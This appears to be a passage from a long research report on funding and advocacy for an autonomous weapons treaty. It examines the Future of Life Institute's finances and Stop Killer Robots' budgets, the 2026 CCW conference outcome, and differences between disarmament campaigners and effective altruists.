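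Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding deal by the end of 2026. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single opponent could block a deal even if it had 98 supporters.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so he is not neutral, but news reports agree with him about the outcome. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday every operative part of it was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

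On Friday night the majority gave way in stages. It first accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions" in place of a "protocol", with a presumption that the instrument would be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. In the text at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

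On 21 November, states gave the convention's expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. During the conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Tegmark complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking.

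Both descriptions are fair. The expert group now has to produce rules, not just hold another general discussion. But the United States and Russia can each still block the final text, and neither has promised to accept anything binding.

### A weak record on both sides

The outcome of the conference supports Ruhl's judgement that a ban which includes the main military powers is not very tractable. Four and a half years after his report, more states want a ban, but the states whose weapons worry him most still refuse. This does not show that his alternative works better.

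The major powers have also been backing away from voluntary commitments. CIGI traces this through a series of summits on responsible military AI. China endorsed the first declaration, in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the second without China. Only 35 of 85 participants signed the third, in Spain, and both the United States and China refused. After that refusal, the United States told the Geneva conference that it preferred voluntary norms.

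These summits were large, whereas Ruhl had recommended talks between a few key states. Such talks have had mixed results. Ryan Hass, who works on the Brookings dialogue, called the Biden administration's one official meeting with China about AI "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue. Hass expected cyberattacks to be the most pressing subject, so autonomous weapons may get little attention. In 2026, when Founders Pledge reviewed its previous four years of work, it cited the nuclear statement as its success rather than an agreement about uncrewed ships or aircraft.

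States that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends, in a forum where no single country has a veto. Campaigners did this with landmines. The great powers would probably stay out, so such a treaty would do little about a clash between American and Chinese autonomous weapons, and a donor who fears that most should prefer Ruhl's approach. A donor more worried about massacres has a better reason to fund the treaty, because it could bind some of the smaller states that might otherwise buy slaughterbots, and it could go ahead without Russia or the United States.

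## Did support for autonomous weapons advocacy fade after 2021?

The accounts of the Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots are only partly consistent with a decline in support for weapons advocacy between November 2021 and March 2023. The Institute released its second *Slaughterbots* film at the start of that period. At the end of it, the Institute published an open letter about the most powerful AI systems, which soon became better known than anything it had done on weapons. A decline would have been unsurprising, especially since effective altruists had never given the subject a high priority.

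The Institute's autonomous weapons work very probably received a smaller share of its growing budget after 2021. There is no good evidence that spending on the work fell, and in 2024 it probably rose.

### Where Buterin's gift went

With Vitalik Buterin's gift, the Future of Life Institute's revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. The same site values the gift at $665.8 million; the revenue figure may be lower because the cryptocurrency lost value before the Institute could sell it. The Institute's *Finances* page confirms that the gift was unconditional, so the Institute could choose how to divide the money between work on autonomous weapons and work on AGI.

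The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record spending of $379.0 million in 2022, including $372.7 million in grants to organisations that the accounts do not name. The Institute also lost $150.8 million on its investments, more than a quarter of what it owned at the start of the year. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022, and to $1.2 million by the end of 2023, which was less than a month's spending.

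But the Institute was not running out of money. It had probably moved most of its endowment to a related organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show contributions of $21.1 million in 2024, of which $21.05 million arrived as investments. The remaining $87,000 is close to the $85,000 that the Institute reports receiving from individual and new donors that year. The Institute says its endowment paid for the rest of its spending. The 2023 figures match in the same way.

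The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $45.2 million, over 99% of the year's revenue, from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the Institute's executive director. The huge grants of 2022 were therefore probably not a burst of giving to other charities, and the drop in 2023 was not a collapse.

In the table, "own programmes" leaves out grants, contracts, awards and management.

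| Year | Total spending | Spending on autonomous weapons | Grants to disarmament groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16.1 million | Not published | No separate total |
| 2022 | $379.0 million, including $5.1 million on own programmes | Not published | Accounts name no recipients |
| 2023 | $16.3 million, including $5.4 million on own programmes | Not published | None among 16 listed grants |
| 2024 | $17.4 million, including $7.4 million on own programmes | Not published | No campaign group among six highlighted grants, but $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for several subjects |
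| 2025 | $46.2 million, including $15.6 million on own programmes | Not published | Accounts name no recipients |
| 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The Institute breaks down its spending by type, such as payroll, travel and grants, and never by cause, so outsiders can't tell whether autonomous weapons got $100,000 or $2 million in a given year.

The Institute's spending on its own programmes tripled between 2022 and 2025, so autonomous weapons could have received the same amount in both years and still become a smaller share of the total. If the Institute spent $500,000 on them each time, their share would have fallen from 9.7% to 3.2%. Keeping the share constant would have required about $1.5 million in 2025. Someone who followed only the Institute's newsletters and press coverage would notice the falling share and might well mistake it for a cut.

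### From films to diplomacy

The Future of Life Institute's activities are better documented than its spending. When the second film came out, Mark Brakel represented the Institute at the CCW's review conference in Geneva. Emilia Javorsky, who led its weapons campaign, promoted the film on several BBC programmes, according to the Institute's newsletter. The Future of Life Institute (2022) later said it had worked throughout 2020–2022 to teach policymakers and the public about lethal autonomous weapons. It had also addressed an intergovernmental conference on the subject at the Austrian foreign minister's invitation.

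In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) says it received more than 33,000 signatures, about 50% more than the 2015 weapons letter had collected by the end of its first year. The report's opening message, from Tegmark and Aguirre, discusses the pause letter and then European and American AI law, but does not mention autonomous weapons. The institute's new film that year, *Artificial Escalation*, was about the use of AI in nuclear command. In the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders cannot stop a crisis because their new system has made events move too fast.

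The 2023 grants had even less to do with drones. The 16 listed add up to about $8.6 million. The largest were $1.86 million for FAR AI, which does research on AI safety, and $1.4 million for a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. None went to a group campaigning against autonomous weapons. The most closely related grant was probably $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies risks from competition between the United States and China. The Institute had also committed millions of dollars over three years to research on the effects of nuclear war, so it had not lost interest in weapons altogether.

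The Institute had put little grant money into autonomous weapons to begin with, so this was less of a turn away from the cause than it looks. Only 2% of the research awards it announced in 2015, at the height of its first weapons campaign, went to work on weapons. Its support had always consisted mainly of its own campaigning, which continued in 2023 in a less visible form.

In February of that year Costa Rica hosted a conference on autonomous weapons for Latin America and the Caribbean, where thirty-three states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Institute says it "intensively advised and supported" the Costa Rican government, and credits the conference with prompting similar meetings in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) names the campaign and a member organisation, FUNPADEM,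 as the conference's supporters and does not mention the Institute. Both accounts can be true, but they make it hard to judge how much the Institute contributed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) states that the institute's work on autonomous weapons "expanded significantly" in 2024. In April, its staff took part in a West African conference in Freetown and a much larger one in Vienna, which had more than 1,000 participants and representatives of 144 states. The institute also wrote a guide to autonomous weapons for diplomats. This time, the report's opening message mentioned the conferences.

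The budget is consistent with an expansion. Spending on policy research and advocacy rose from $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024, while spending on education and outreach fell from $3.2 million to $2.1 million. The policy figure also includes work on the European Union's AI Act, a failed California AI safety bill, and a campaign against deepfakes, so most of the rise may have been unrelated to weapons.

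Staff lists are another rough measure. The 2023 report listed 21 employees, one of whom, Anna Hehir, had autonomous weapons in her job title. A year later, the staff numbered 22, Hehir was head of military AI, and a colleague who had worked on American policy now led on AI and national security. Counting job titles misses people who work on several subjects, as Brakel does, but the titles don't suggest that the Institute closed its weapons programme after the pause letter.

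The shift from films to conferences could by itself make a campaign seem to fade. Tens of millions of people saw *Slaughterbots*, while a meeting of foreign ministry officials in Freetown gets little public attention, even if it does more to bring a treaty closer.

### A grant for several subjects

The closest thing to a large disarmament grant was the $1.5 million the Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists in September 2024. Scientists founded the Federation in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, and it advises policymakers on science and security. The Federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month project on how AI affects global risks. The project includes expert workshops, fellowships and research, and ends with a summit in Washington in 2026.

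The project covers nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security, among other subjects. The announcement does not break down the funding by subject. If the money were split equally among those four, military autonomy would get $375,000, nearly three times as much as Heather Roff's award in 2015. The real figure could be much lower or higher.

The Federation promised to use the grant to study the risks and inform policy, not to run a treaty campaign. That is closer to what Ruhl recommended to donors than to what Stop Killer Robots does, so the grant counts as support for work on autonomous weapons but only weakly as support for advocacy.

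Another grant that year may have helped the treaty campaign indirectly. The Institute gave $294,160 to The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, for a project on leadership that considers long-term risks. The project was not about autonomous weapons, but The Elders later co-sponsored a forum on them with the Institute.

### Stop Killer Robots' budget

Stop Killer Robots has always had far less money than the Institute has had since Buterin's gift. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) shows income of $1.38 million in the year to March 2020 and $1.16 million in the following year. This 16% fall came too early to be part of any decline in support after 2021. The campaign also needed less money because the pandemic had stopped most travel.

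Mines Action Canada, a founding member of the campaign, managed the campaign's money until August 2025. Its *Biennial Report* records campaign spending of $1.96 million in the year to March 2024 and $1.83 million in the next. The summary does not specify Canadian or American dollars. If they are American, the campaign spent about 40% more in the later year than the $1.32 million it spent in the year to March 2020. If they are Canadian, $1.83 million is roughly US$1.3 million, about the same as before the pandemic and less after inflation. Neither reading suggests a collapse, though these totals leave a two-year gap.

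One part of the budget did shrink, namely the campaign's small grants to its member organisations for work in their own countries, such as lobbying members of parliament.

| Period | Small grants to members | Member organisations at the end | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2022 | $417,000 | 183 | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation |
| Year to March 2023 | $309,200 | 232 | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation |
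| Year to March 2024 | $224,900 | 253 | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, United Peace International |
| Year to March 2025 | $232,280 | 274 | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, United Peace International |

The grants fell by 44% in three years, while the number of members rose by half. Grants in the last two years each covered ten months instead of twelve, so the monthly amount fell by less, by a third.

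Donors may have become less generous, but the campaign may also have chosen to spend its money differently. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) records that the campaign's staff grew to eight people and that a research team started work at the end of that year. By March 2024 the team was tracking new weapons and the positions of 186 states. Money for researchers is still support for the campaign, even if a member group in Togo or Peru receives less.

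A gap in leadership may also have mattered. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) reports that its coordinator, Richard Moyes, stepped down in January 2024, and an executive director took over only a year later. In the meantime, the member organisations on the steering committee coordinated the staff.

The campaign's political support kept growing after 2021. The campaign counted 70 states in favour of a binding instrument in its report for 2021, 90 at the end of 2022, 117 by March 2024 and more than 120 a year later. Supporting a treaty in principle is easier than agreeing to start negotiations, but this growth is evidence against a decline in the cause as a whole.

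### Who pays for the campaign

Stop Killer Robots names no effective-altruist organisation among its funders, and it does not name the Future of Life Institute either. Most of its money comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. United Peace International, a private Japanese donor, has paid for some outreach and advocacy.

Some of the donors could still have been effective altruists. According to the report for the year to March 2021, an anonymous group of private donors in Geneva gave through the Swiss foundation, though nothing suggests that any of them was an effective altruist. If effective altruists never funded the campaign, a fall in its income can't have been caused by their withdrawing support.

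Heavy dependence on one source also makes the campaign's income a poor measure of general support. If the Geneva group gave a third less one year, income would fall sharply even if everyone else cared as much as before. Stop Killer Robots knows this dependence is a risk, and its *Annual Report 2024* lists finding more donors and securing multi-year funding as the priority for 2025.

### Five months in 2025

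Stop Killer Robots' latest accounts, in its *Annual Report 2025*, show income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs and a surplus of 734,763 francs. These accounts are the easiest to misread because, next to the earlier totals, they look like those of an ordinary year in which the campaign saved more than half its income.

The figures cover only August to December. The campaign had incorporated as a Swiss association in 2023, but the association had no funds or staff in 2024 and began operating only in August 2025. Multiplying the figures by 12/5 would also give a misleading estimate for a full year (2.9 million francs, a record), because foundations often pay a year's grant in one instalment. The surplus suggests that some of the income may have been meant for 2026.

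Spending in those months is also a poor guide to a trend. The association spent 68,351 francs on national programmes, which looks tiny beside the small grants of earlier years, but it may not have paid a full round of grants in that time. The currency also changed, as did the accounting year, which used to run from April to March. A fair comparison will require a full year of the association's accounts.

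The campaign also broadened its work in 2025. It now covers AI that helps people choose targets, as well as weapons that select targets automatically, and it has started to look at how companies collect the personal data that such systems might use. A treaty on autonomous weapons is still its main aim, but a rise in its income would no longer mean an equal rise in funding for work on the treaty.

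### The New York forum

The best evidence that support did not fade is a forum on autonomous weapons held at Nigeria House in New York on 23 September 2026, during the yearly gathering of world leaders at the UN. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it with the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. The other sponsors were the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders.

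The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists speakers including the UN's human rights and disarmament chiefs, the Austrian foreign minister, the Nigerian defence minister General Christopher Musa, and the former Colombian president and Nobel Peace Prize winner Juan Manuel Santos. They wanted the CCW's review conference in November to open negotiations on a binding treaty. Musa added that the rules should assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.

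The Future of Life Institute had not given up on autonomous weapons five years after its last *Slaughterbots* film. It was working directly with governments on the same demand as Stop Killer Robots, whereas its 2015 letter had only asked governments to act.

The forum is weaker evidence about funding, because the Institute has not published what it spent, and a one-day event with ten sponsors might have cost it very little. It also doesn't show that weapons kept their share of the Institute's attention. At the time, the four recent projects in its website's menu were an index of AI companies' safety practices and three "pro-human" campaigns and events about AI in general. The Institute now employs more than 35 people, so it can run a serious weapons programme while most of its staff work on other things.

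### The Anthropic dispute as a test of attention

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had brought autonomous weapons to the attention of many people who rarely thought about them. Effective altruists appear to have discussed that side of the story, since the EA Forum's page about autonomous weapons has ten posts from February. This suggests they had not stopped caring about the weapons.

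This may reflect forum users' interest in Anthropic, whose chief executive once advised Open Philanthropy, more than their interest in autonomous weapons. Many would have followed any serious fight between Anthropic and the government, whatever it was about. The other 2026 posts are a better test. There are five, compared with twelve from all earlier years combined, so interest seems to have been higher than usual even outside that month. The numbers are small, though, and depend on which posts users label as being about weapons.

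Tegmark used his statement on the Pentagon's ultimatum to restate the Institute's position. This suggests how advocacy on autonomous weapons can continue after an organization shifts its focus to AGI. The Institute already watches companies such as Anthropic because of AGI, so one statement about them can serve both causes. This overlap also makes it harder to measure how much of the Institute's work goes to each.

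A few posts show attention to autonomous weapons, but they take little effort to write, and no effective-altruist funder has announced a large programme on the subject in response to the dispute.

### Changed priorities or lost income?

A change in priorities best explains the Institute's record. After March 2023 it put most of its new effort into advanced AI, as its grants, publications and projects show. Autonomous weapons therefore received a smaller share of its effort without any cut in funding. This explanation does not apply in the same way to effective-altruist funders, who had spent almost nothing on the weapons before 2021. If there is any trend in their support, it is slightly upward, since Founders Pledge made its grants for rules on uncrewed weapons in 2023.

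Lost income is a much less convincing explanation. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruism lost one of its largest donors, the exchange's founder Sam Bankman-Fried. But the Institute received only $21,898 from donors in the whole of 2022, so it did not depend on FTX grants. Its spending on its own programmes rose in each of the next three years, so its heavy investment losses in 2022 did not force it to cut back either. Nothing in Stop Killer Robots' reports connects it with FTX.

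FTX's collapse could still have had an indirect effect. Other donors had to fill the gaps it left, and they may have been less willing to try a cause that was new to them. That might help explain why effective-altruist funding for work on autonomous weapons, which hardly fell, did not grow faster.

### Doubt about a ban, and gaps in the records

Some donors may have decided that a ban would not work. Ruhl argued this in 2022, just when support is supposed to have faded, and the donors who followed his advice paid for research and talks. But they had not been funding a treaty campaign before, so his report influenced where new money went without taking existing money from campaigners. The Institute, which had the most to reconsider, still wanted a treaty four years later. If doubt about a ban does reduce support, the effect is more likely to appear after November 2026, when the review conference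 failed to agree to negotiate one.

Poor records can make support appear to have declined when it did not. For example, the Institute's grants for 2023 total $9.9 million in its annual report and $9.2 million in its later audit. Most of the difference is $657,760 of contracts and awards, which are counted as grantmaking in the annual report but listed separately in the audit. Excluding contracts and awards reduces the 2024 total from $8.4 million to $7.3 million. Comparing the annual report's figure for 2023 with the audit's figure for 2024 gives a fall of 27%, but the fall is 21% using only the audit and 15% using only the annual reports.

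Those differences matter much less than the missing figure for spending on autonomous weapons advocacy. Without it, the published accounts don't show whether the Institute's support rose or fell after 2021. Its spending could have fallen from $1 million in 2021, when it made a film, to $300,000 in 2023, when it mostly advised diplomats, or risen from $300,000 in 2021 to $1 million in 2024.

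## How did disarmament organisations read these priorities?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons worked alongside the Future of Life Institute for more than a decade, though they could not see how it divided its budget. In public they nearly always welcomed its help. Hardly any of them have mentioned effective altruists' decision to put AGI first, so it is much harder to tell what they thought of it.

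### Allies from the start

The campaign noticed the Institute within weeks of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) welcomed the Institute's letter on AI research and the inclusion of autonomous weapons in the attached agenda. Heather Roff had spoken about the weapons at the conference. She belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that had co-founded the campaign. The announcement also quoted, without objection, the Institute's aim "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", so the campaign knew from the beginning that its new ally had larger concerns than weapons.

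Later that year Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* (2015) publicised Roff's grant and the group's part in her project. In 2017 the campaign hosted the Geneva screening of *Slaughterbots*, as Common Dreams (2017) reported. Wright, a politics lecturer and member of a robot arms control group, answered accusations that the film was scaremongering by saying that facial recognition and targeting algorithms already existed. He described the film as the campaign's own, which suggests how closely people associated the campaign with the Future of Life Institute.

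Four leading campaigners were also guests on the Future of Life Institute's podcast: Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Article 36 signed the Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. For the second film, the Future of Life Institute (2021) announced a panel in which Tegmark and Russell would discuss the technology and Moyes would give civil society's view.

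All this is good evidence that campaigners were willing to work with the Institute, but weak evidence of what they thought about its priorities. People rarely criticise a useful ally in public, and both Roff and Asaro had received research grants from the Institute.

### Two reasons to ban the same weapon

The two sides agreed more about what to ban than about why. For many campaigners, the wrong begins when a machine sorts people into targets, before anyone has died. In *Real Stories*, Moyes describes the problem as bureaucratisation, or "fitting the world into little boxes". An autonomous weapon is an extreme case because it kills whoever fits the box. The campaign calls this digital dehumanisation. Stop Killer Robots (2021) wanted states to prohibit every system that uses sensors to target people, and set no minimum number of deaths.

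*WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) describes how such sorting can go wrong. Ray Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which has opposed war since 1915. In "signature strikes", drone operators attacked people because of patterns in their behaviour, without knowing who they were, and caused thousands of civilian casualties. An AI weapon could have similar patterns written into its code. Face recognition also makes more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, partly because many of its datasets contain mostly lighter-skinned men. An army that treats every man of fighting age as a militant is choosing targets partly by sex. Acheson says these concerns are "not hypothetical" and points to Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza.

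Russell started from the number of people a weapon could kill. In his interview with Crowder, he compared autonomous weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same step as often as necessary. Killing could grow in the same way. He added that anyone with only a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, since autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands. Jaan Tallinn, the Institute's co-founder, similarly told Gizmodo that the weapons were a "perfect tool" for terrorists and rogue states because so few people are needed to operate them. Founders Pledge was more concerned about escalation and how an arms race would affect the safety of AGI.

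A gun on the Korean border shows why the difference matters. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) describes the SGR-A1, a fixed weapon for guarding the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. It reportedly finds human-sized targets with motion detectors and thermal imaging, and has an optional autonomous mode, although people supervise it through cameras. It could hardly kill 100,000 people, because it cannot move and nobody may enter the area it guards. Yet the campaign wants to prohibit guns that pick out people with sensors and fire at them by themselves.

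Suppose guns of this kind killed 50 people a year for 30 years, 1,500 in total. An autonomous boat that never fired at anyone, but raised the chance of a nuclear war with a billion deaths by 0.001 percentage points, would cause 10,000 deaths on average. A donor who counts deaths should worry more about the boat. Even if the donor considered being killed by a machine five times worse than being killed by a person, the guns' toll would count as only 7,500 deaths. Someone who thinks no machine should ever choose a human target would reject this calculation.

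| System | If the wrong is a machine choosing people | If the measure is expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A border gun that selects and shoots people | Central | Minor, unless a mistaken shot starts a war |
| Software that lists people for strikes that officers approve | Closely related | Depends on how many more civilians die |
| A container of 200,000 slaughterbots | Central | Central |
| An autonomous boat that tracks nuclear submarines | Secondary | Central, if it makes nuclear war more likely |

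The two sides also tend to fear opposite qualities in the machines. Acheson quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who thinks AI weapons are dangerous because the technology is "a bit crap", not because it is very powerful. People fear slaughterbots and AGI because they might work too well. Better engineering would therefore weaken part of the campaigners' case and strengthen the Institute's. But Acheson also warns that someone could deliberately program a weapon to hunt people with certain characteristics, which is the danger in the Institute's films.

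### The same dispute, two statements

The two sides differ in emphasis, and each borrows from the other. After six years of talks in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots listed proliferation and international stability among its concerns, alongside moral and legal ones, and the Institute now talks about dignity.

The Future of Life Institute and Human Rights Watch both commented on the Pentagon's break with Anthropic within a few days in 2026. Tegmark's statement for the Institute began by calling fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty", then warned that the weapons could fuel escalation and give terrorists a cheap means of mass destruction. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that the weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, that holding anyone accountable would be hard, and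 that biased software could do the most harm to people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Both organisations wanted a prohibition, and neither statement mentioned AGI.

They differed more about the companies. Tegmark commended both Anthropic and OpenAI for defending human control. A few days later, Human Rights Watch pointed out that OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. *When algorithms go to war*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, is harsher still. It counts both companies among those that have brought AI into warfare, and cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. People who fear AGI expect AI companies to make the most important decisions about it, so they have a particular reason to praise the companies when they behave well. Campaigners who mainly see the companies as military suppliers have less reason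 to soften their criticism.

Russell and Acheson also disagree about how much to prohibit. Russell complained to Crowder that people mistook his goal for a ban on all military AI, and he defended using AI in logistics, intelligence and missile defence. Acheson does want a ban on all military AI. PAX and Human Rights Watch ask for less, so not all of the movement shares Acheson's position.

### The campaign widens its work

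In 2025, Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate to cover AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, "the automation of harm by armed actors". Nicole van Rooijen, who became executive director that January, explains the decision in the group's annual report. She argues that a lack of rules has let states and companies use such systems almost without restraint, and that civilians are already suffering as a result.

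She calls one part of the new work "the pipeline of harm". Someone collects personal data without informed consent, someone else misuses it to control people, and an algorithm uses it to pick targets. The campaign can therefore pressure people who never touch a weapon. With the Italian fund manager Etica, it has asked investors to support a treaty. It also published an interview about Lavender and a similar Israeli system.

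With this change, the campaign has less in common with *Slaughterbots*, in which no human approves the killings, and more with Ruhl's work for Founders Pledge, which also covered software that advises people. Ruhl most feared that such software could contribute to a war between nuclear powers, whereas the campaign says the software already helps to kill civilians. Research on why officers approve bad recommendations would be useful to both, though they would still disagree about a ban.

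Solovyeva and Hynek argue that campaigners become more likely to oversimplify and lose focus as they add issues. They asked why the campaign had not achieved a ban after ten years, when campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had succeeded faster. They blame a coalition so broad that its message became inconsistent, and a habit of linking autonomous weapons to other issues and to science fiction. They published this two years before the campaign widened its mandate, and they do not object to a ban as such.

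Their argument also raises doubts about how much famous scientists and films helped campaigners. They think images of the Terminator made it easier for opponents to dismiss the campaign. *Slaughterbots* is a poor example of that problem, because its drones are small, obey their owners and have no minds of their own. But the film depicted a worst case, and critics such as Scharre attacked that scenario's realism rather than the case for human control.

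Solovyeva and Hynek wrote that the campaign for a treaty had failed "despite all the resources, means and support at its disposal". If they are right, a larger grant from effective altruists might not have changed the result.

A committee of nine organisations oversees the campaign. Its members include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, PAX and ICRAC, but not the Future of Life Institute. This is not evidence of a quarrel, since more than 290 of the coalition's 301 members at the end of 2025 had no seat on the committee either.

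### What campaigners have said about AGI

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded ICRAC, has come closest to answering the effective altruists. In 2023 many AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sharkey replied in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one", and that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems".

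Sharkey's disagreement is about probability more than values. In the earlier illustration, anyone who put the chance of an AGI catastrophe at only 1% should already have preferred work on weapons, and he evidently thinks the chance is lower. But he did not mention effective altruism, the Future of Life Institute or weapons. His examples of fundamental problems were inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, courts, job interviews and airports. In the same collection of comments, several academics with no role in the campaign called the extinction warning a distraction. His reply is good evidence that one prominent campaigner rejects the main reason for ranking AGI first, but weak evidence of how disarmament organisations felt about their place in the ranking.

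Wareham (2018), then the campaign's coordinator, told people worried about AI that autonomous weapons were what they should worry about. Six military powers, including the United States, China and Russia, were already spending money to develop them. She was competing for the same public concern as people who warned about AGI, but her advice does not imply that AGI is harmless.

If Wareham, Moyes or Acheson has commented publicly on effective altruists' money or rankings, the comment is hard to find. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, Asaro or Docherty may well have said something in one of their many talks and interviews. What campaigners thought when an effective-altruist donor chose AGI therefore mostly has to be inferred.

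### What a funder's choice might tell a campaigner

No campaign seems to have complained publicly that a donor turned it down because of 80,000 Hours' list. Such a complaint would be good evidence that campaigners took the list to mean that funders consider autonomous weapons unimportant. Stop Killer Robots does worry in its reports about depending on one main source of money, but it does not blame effective altruists for this.

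The lack of a grant would also be weak evidence that a funder thinks the weapons are unimportant. Suppose a campaigner thinks a funder is equally likely to consider them unimportant or to consider them important but not the top priority. Suppose also that a funder who thinks they are important gives only 5% of the time, because the top priority takes nearly all the money, while one who thinks they are unimportant never gives. A refusal would then raise the chance that the funder thinks the weapons are unimportant from 50% to only about 51%.

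Disarmament organisations could also have concluded that effective altruists care about the weapons only as a means to something else. Aguirre gave campaigners some grounds for this when he argued that a weapons treaty would be good practice for governing AGI. The Institute's partners would have had reason to object if it had seemed willing to accept a treaty that set a precedent but left guns like the SGR-A1 legal. A public argument about the treaty's text or a campaigner's refusal to share a platform would be evidence that they objected.

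Instead, in 2021 the Institute adopted a demand very similar to the campaign's, for a ban on weapons that target people, and the Red Cross co-sponsored the Institute's forum in September 2026. This cooperation doesn't show whether campaigners knew about Aguirre's argument and didn't mind it, or had never read a post on the EA Forum.

Campaigners could also conclude that funders think a ban is hopeless, since Ruhl published his doubts in 2022. There seems to be no public evidence that his advice affected them, such as a reply from a campaigner, or a donor or diplomat citing him when withdrawing support. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that in May 2025, when 96 countries attended the UN General Assembly's first meeting on the weapons, Wareham urged states to commit to treaty negotiations that year. She would probably have sounded hopeful whatever she privately expected, since pessimism discourages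 supporters.

Of the three messages, this one could do a campaign the most damage, because donors who act on it can help make it true. Suppose a ban has a 10% chance with enough money and a 6% chance without it. If donors leave because 10% is too low, the chance falls to 6%, and the next donor has a better reason to leave. Campaigners would then have a reason to resent Ruhl's claim about where a dollar does most good, even if he is right.

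### Ranking lower and opposing

Effective altruists can reply that they rank some problems lower without opposing work on them. Someone who gives to malaria research because a dollar does more good there has nothing against cancer research. No funder seems to have said this to the campaigners directly, but it follows from how cause prioritization works. 80,000 Hours expects its own list to be partly wrong, and Open Philanthropy gave the Institute general support during its weapons campaign.

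The reply is fair to those two organisations, but it does not apply to everyone. Bogosian opposed a ban, and Ruhl advised donors against funding one. A campaign that needs money may also get no more from a donor who ranks it twentieth than from one who opposes it.

The distinction matters more for help that takes little effort. Someone who merely ranks autonomous weapons below the risk from AGI can still sign a pledge, explain the technology to diplomats or speak to a reporter. Tallinn, for example, has funded work on existential risk for years and has also spoken out against autonomous weapons.
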